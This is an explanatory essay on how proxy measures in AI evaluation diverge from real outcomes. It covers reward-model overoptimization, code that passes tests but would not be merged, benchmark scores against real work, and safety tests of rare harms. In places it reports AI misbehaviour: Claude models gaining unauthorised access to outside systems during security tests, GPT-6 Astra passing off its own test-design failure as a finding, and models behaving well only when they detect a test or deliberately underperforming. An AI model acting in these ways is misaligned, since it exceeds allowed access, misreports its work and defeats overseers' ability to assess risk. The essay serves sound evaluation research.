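Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, which predicts which answers people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when optimising for the predicted reward goes too far. They needed to measure the true outcome repeatedly, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised answers against the proxies by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning.

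The gold reward rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), after which further training does harm.

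At the same divergence, reinforcement learning produced less improvement and less over-optimisation than best-of-n. The relation between proxy reward and gold reward was similar for the two methods. Larger assistants started from a higher level and gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold rewards grew about as much as it did for smaller assistants, so greater capability did not make up for a flawed proxy.

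*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train an assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The outcome was GPT-4's preferences. Gao and colleagues' formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

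*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) estimates how the highest gold reward reached by optimisation depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. It trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted this peak reward with the formula a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Under this formula, M would have to rise from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion to match the gain from raising it from 600 to 300,000.

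All three studies used another model to supply the outcome, so they show how over-optimisation develops but not how soon it would begin to harm real users.

### Testing the proxy as part of a feedback process

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, compares optimisation with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by matching the supply of steam to demand. The governor opens a valve when the engine needs more steam and closes it when the engine needs less. The talk argues that optimising a proxy is supposed to create a similar match, with each gain in the proxy bringing a gain in the target. Optimisation stops being useful when gains in the proxy no longer bring matching gains in the target, and a correlation measured at the start doesn't show when that will happen.

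Evaluators can therefore test a proxy by measuring the outcome again after each round of optimisation and comparing the latest gain with the predicted one. In the bluffing example, going from one answer per question to four is predicted to add 17 points and adds 15. Going from four to 16 is predicted to add another eight points but loses five. A single audit at four answers per question would probably miss the danger, because the mean residual there is only −2 points and the company would need about 4,000 labels to detect it.

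The company would need about 1,200 labels at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point loss at the next step. About 430 labels in total would be enough if graders can assess two answers to the same question. The company would keep the original four answers, add 12 more, and send a new answer only if its score is strictly higher. The chosen answer then stays the same for nearly two-thirds of questions, and those questions need no labels.

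The labels have to be fresh, and the graders must not be part of what the company optimises. If the company uses the labels from one round to train the assistant for the next, the assistant may learn the graders' weaknesses as well as the judge's.

### Code that passes tests

Automatic tests of code are a proxy too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model gets credit for a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one. They didn't know who had written each change, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests.

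The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided all the acceptance rates by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7.

Without the adjustment, METR's figures imply that maintainers would accept about 38% of AI changes that pass the tests, 30 percentage points below the rate for human changes. The gap is roughly four standard errors. Passing the tests is therefore not a sufficient proxy for acceptance when comparing human and AI code. METR cautions that the comparison is unequal because the models had a single attempt, while the human authors could revise after feedback. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes.

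The evidence is weaker for comparisons between models. If maintainers accepted 38% of passing changes from every model, the tests would overstate every model's usefulness, but calibration would correct this. Acceptance rates would rise only 38% as fast as pass rates, so the gap between them would grow by about 17 points a year. METR found that the gap grew by less than this, 15.5 points a year before adjustment, so its growth is not evidence that a pass is losing its meaning.

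The one sign of a real difference between models is that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. But each model had only 30 to 63 passing changes. With 60 changes from each of two models, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in acceptance rates only if it was at least about 25 percentage points.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so a different but valid solution can fail. This was rare in the METR sample, where maintainers found that tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 problems.

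In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR had sixteen experienced developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. A follow-up with later tools suggested a speed-up, but the result was unreliable because many developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI.

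Neither trial tests whether benchmark scores are sufficient, because each compares work with and without AI instead of comparing tools with different scores. A slowdown at a pass rate of 50% is compatible with a calibration function in which tools start to save time at 70%.

### Benchmarks and real work

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks its own employees do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output against the standards they apply to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria. The two models also scored similarly on Epoch's index of benchmark performance, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

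*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer versions of both models and found that the match did not last. The two again roughly tied on the index, but when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra still averaged 65% while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No calibration function can turn one index score into both figures, so the result is evidence against the index being sufficient for this kind of work. The main doubt is whether the gap would persist on a larger set of tasks. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so they could not have replaced the graders.

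An average can hide differences that matter for a particular job. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but behind it on software engineering, where Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Separate scores for each area might therefore predict performance at work even if the overall index does not.

Hong also found that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees. This is only a difference in level, because a model can be far better than its predecessors and still fall short of a fixed standard. Hong and colleagues explain that an output meeting 65% of the criteria is still a failed task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

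The choice of tasks also affects the average. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the average low, even as AI takes over more of the work.

Benchmarks of paid work are meant to narrow the gap between test questions and real jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could do a whole job. GDPval, one such benchmark, covers 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation tasks and training data, tested five models on the public version and on its own unpublished extended version.

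Another benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, uses freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The table includes two results from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's version | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | – |
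| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |

Every model did worse on Mercor's version, which could be because its tasks are harder. Calibration could correct for that, but Fable 5 ranked last on the public version and first on Mercor's, so no function that rises with the public score can fit all five results. Fable 5 also completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, despite having a lower public score.

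One possible explanation is that developers have trained some models on tasks like those in the public version, which would raise their scores without making the models more useful. The figures don't establish this, and Mercor benefits commercially if customers distrust public benchmarks. Among the other four models, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7, but four models are too few to draw a conclusion from.

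### Harms that are too rare or hidden to label

Safety tests stand in for outcomes that are too serious to wait for, such as an AI system sabotaging its developer's work or helping someone build a weapon. Labelling randomly chosen cases is of limited use even for less serious harms. If an evaluator checks n such cases and finds no harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Showing that a harm occurs in fewer than one in ten million conversations would therefore take about 30 million labelled conversations with no instance of it.

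Developers can use past conversations to simulate how people will use a new model. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) cites an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million conversations that predicted how often behaviours would occur after release. The typical prediction was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could still occur nearly 5,000 times daily in a service that sends a billion messages a day.

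Some harms also go unnoticed when they occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and Anthropic later found the fourth case among them.

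It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious. The absence of others is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence that the search catches most such incidents. A search that detects only half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time.

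### When a model recognises a test

A safety test can predict a model's behaviour in deployment only if the model behaves similarly in both settings. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. If it does, the same test result corresponds to a different rate of harm in real use.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test. The old version misbehaves in 1% of other cases and detects half of tests, so evaluators observe a rate of 0.5%. The new version misbehaves in 2% of other cases but detects 95% of tests, so evaluators observe a rate of 0.1%. The observed rate has fallen to a fifth of its old value while the rate in real use has doubled, which is another instance of the surrogate paradox.

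If developers train a model by penalising misbehaviour in tests, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better everywhere or by recognising tests more often and behaving well in them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

The bias can also make a model look less safe. In the four security incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If a model treats a test as having no real consequences, it may take actions that it would avoid in real use. Removing cues that reveal a test can therefore raise or lower the observed rate of misbehaviour, and either change is evidence that the original test was not comparable with deployment.

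Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses several kinds of evidence to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Three of the report's eight main claims are that the models probably do not have strong hidden capabilities, that harm from the misalignment Anthropic already knows about is likely to be small, and that monitoring and restrictions would probably prevent most other serious harm.

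Anthropic also claims that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely" to have escaped its notice. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. From each kind of evidence alone, it concludes only that such an oversight is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger combined conclusion therefore requires that the four kinds of evidence do not all fail for the same reason. If models recognise tests, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones could be misleading. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that dangerous capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

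In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

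If Anthropic's methods would give similar results at a higher level of risk, those results are weak evidence that the risk is low. Deployment experience avoids part of this problem because it involves real outcomes. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, based its confidence partly on several weeks of use without a major incident. But a few weeks of use can rule out only harms that are both frequent and visible, and provide little evidence about a more capable successor.

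The argument from limited capabilities has to be made again for each new model, and it also depends on a proxy. Evaluators infer what a model can do from its test performance, so a model that deliberately performed badly would appear less dangerous than it was. The reviewers' own conclusion therefore also depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models probably have no strong hidden capabilities.
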